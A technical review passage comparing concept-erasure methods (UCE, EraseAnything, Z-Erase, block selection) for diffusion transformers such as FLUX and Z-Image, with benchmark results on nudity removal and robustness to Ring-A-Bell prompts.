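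FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are diffusion transformers. Their text and image tokens pass through the same attention operation, in which each token can attend to every other. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) classes FLUX as a dual-stream model, meaning that it has separate query, key and value matrices for text and images. Single-stream models such as Z-Image use the same matrices for both.

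In a dual-stream model, the text's key and value matrices do roughly the same job as $W_K$ and $W_V$ in a U-Net. But the text tokens also attend to the image tokens, so their vectors change from block to block and from one denoising step to the next. UCE's formula assumes that every layer receives the same fixed embedding $c$. This is true in Stable Diffusion 1, but not in a dual-stream model beyond the first block. This may be why UCE did poorly on FLUX in Lee, Kim and Hwang's tests, where 65% of one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts still produced nudity, compared with 88% before the edit. They kept UCE's default settings, so a version adapted to FLUX might do better.

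Single-stream models pose a more serious problem. If the rows of $H_{\text{img}}$ and $H_{\text{txt}}$ are the image and text vectors, a weight change $\Delta W$ affects both:

$$\begin{bmatrix} H_{\text{img}} \\ H_{\text{txt}} \end{bmatrix}(W + \Delta W)$$

Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of these shared matrices made Z-Image produce noise, whichever layers they trained. Ignoring the target's token in the attention map avoids the noise, but misspelling "Eiffel" as "Eiffle" made the tower reappear.

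### EraseAnything and Z-Erase

Gao, Lu and colleagues present *EraseAnything* as the first erasure method for this generation of models. It trains LoRA factors in FLUX's text branch. It chooses the weights by type, as Concept Ablation does, and does not search for the blocks that control a concept.

Training alternates between two levels, for which *FlowErase-RL* gives formulas. One level erases the target concept with a version of ESD's loss and a term that reduces attention to the concept's tokens, much as MACE does but without an image mask. The other level protects unrelated concepts with the ordinary training loss and a comparison of attention features between concepts. ESD's training target keeps its form but uses velocities (the direction in which the latent should move) instead of noise predictions.

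In Lee, Kim and Hwang's tests on FLUX, EraseAnything reduced the success rate of one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 88% to 29%. Concept Ablation's older loss, trained on the same modules, reduced it from 88% to 12%, with a slightly lower CLIP score (0.302 versus 0.305).

Z-Erase makes low-rank training possible in a single-stream model by applying the change only to text tokens. Image tokens continue to use $W$, while text tokens use $W + \Delta W$. To limit the damage, Jiang and colleagues compare the gradient of the erasure loss, $g_e$, with that of a loss on retained prompts, $g_p$. The update follows

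$$g_e + \lambda g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-\,g_e\cdot g_p - \varepsilon}{\|g_p\|^2}\right)$$

so the retention loss has no influence until an erasure step would harm it by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. In practice the program estimates $\lambda$ from recent changes in the retention loss, which avoids computing the two gradients separately.

On I2P prompts with Z-Image Turbo, they compared Z-Erase with older methods, giving the trained ones the same text-only restriction:

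| Method | NudeNet detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 649 | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| UCE | 157 | 38.4 | 21.7 |
| MACE | 199 | 28.8 | 30.5 |
| EraseAnything | 294 | 26.6 | 31.1 |
| Zarei and colleagues' block selection | 356 | 32.7 | 27.1 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.5 | 31.3 |

UCE erased as much as Z-Erase but badly damaged ordinary images. Under the Ring-A-Bell attack, the model edited with Z-Erase still produced nudity 25% of the time, compared with 93% for the unedited model.

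If text and image tokens share the matrix $W$, a developer cannot merge a text-only edit $\Delta W$ into it, because the image tokens would then use the edit too. The edit needs extra code that treats the two kinds of token differently, and a user who downloads the model can remove that code. In a dual-stream model, the text has its own matrices, so a developer can merge the edit.

### How much of the U-Net approach carries over

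Low-rank training has transferred best to models without a U-Net, as the results on FLUX and Z-Image show. Choosing blocks by concept has had more mixed results, though it worked well in Zarei and colleagues' own test on PixArt-α. On Z-Image Turbo, Jiang and colleagues found that block selection erased objects such as churches better than any other method they tested, lowering a CLIP-based score for the target from 24.7 to 17.5. For styles, it lowered the score only from 33.6 to 31.2, while Z-Erase lowered it to 26.1. These figures come from a competing group's implementation of block selection, and the paper lists identical FID and CLIP scores for the models with nudity and violence erased, which suggests a copying error.

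Closed-form edits lose strength even within the U-Net family. SPEED's edit had worked well on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Novello and Tonello found that CLIP still recognised Van Gogh's style in 92% of the images Stable Diffusion XL generated after the edit.

Edited text encoders still partly suppress concepts when copied into other models without retraining. Copying HiRM-R's CLIP encoder into FLUX lowered the success rate of one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 88% to 38%, even though CLIP gives FLUX only a summary vector and a separate T5 encoder supplies the individual words. Adding the same encoder to EraseAnything lowered its rate from 29% to 3%. When Farashah and colleagues copied both the CLIP and T5 encoders from their edited Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX, the average attack success rate fell from 66% to 25%. In some of the remaining detections, NudeNet had mistakenly flagged clothed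 people.

Other parts of the approach seem to be based only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. These include HOSE's separate limits for early, middle and late layers, MACE's fusion of 100 LoRAs, and ConceptPrune's removal of individual feed-forward weights. HOSE's limits would need the most rethinking because they rely on every layer receiving the same text embeddings.
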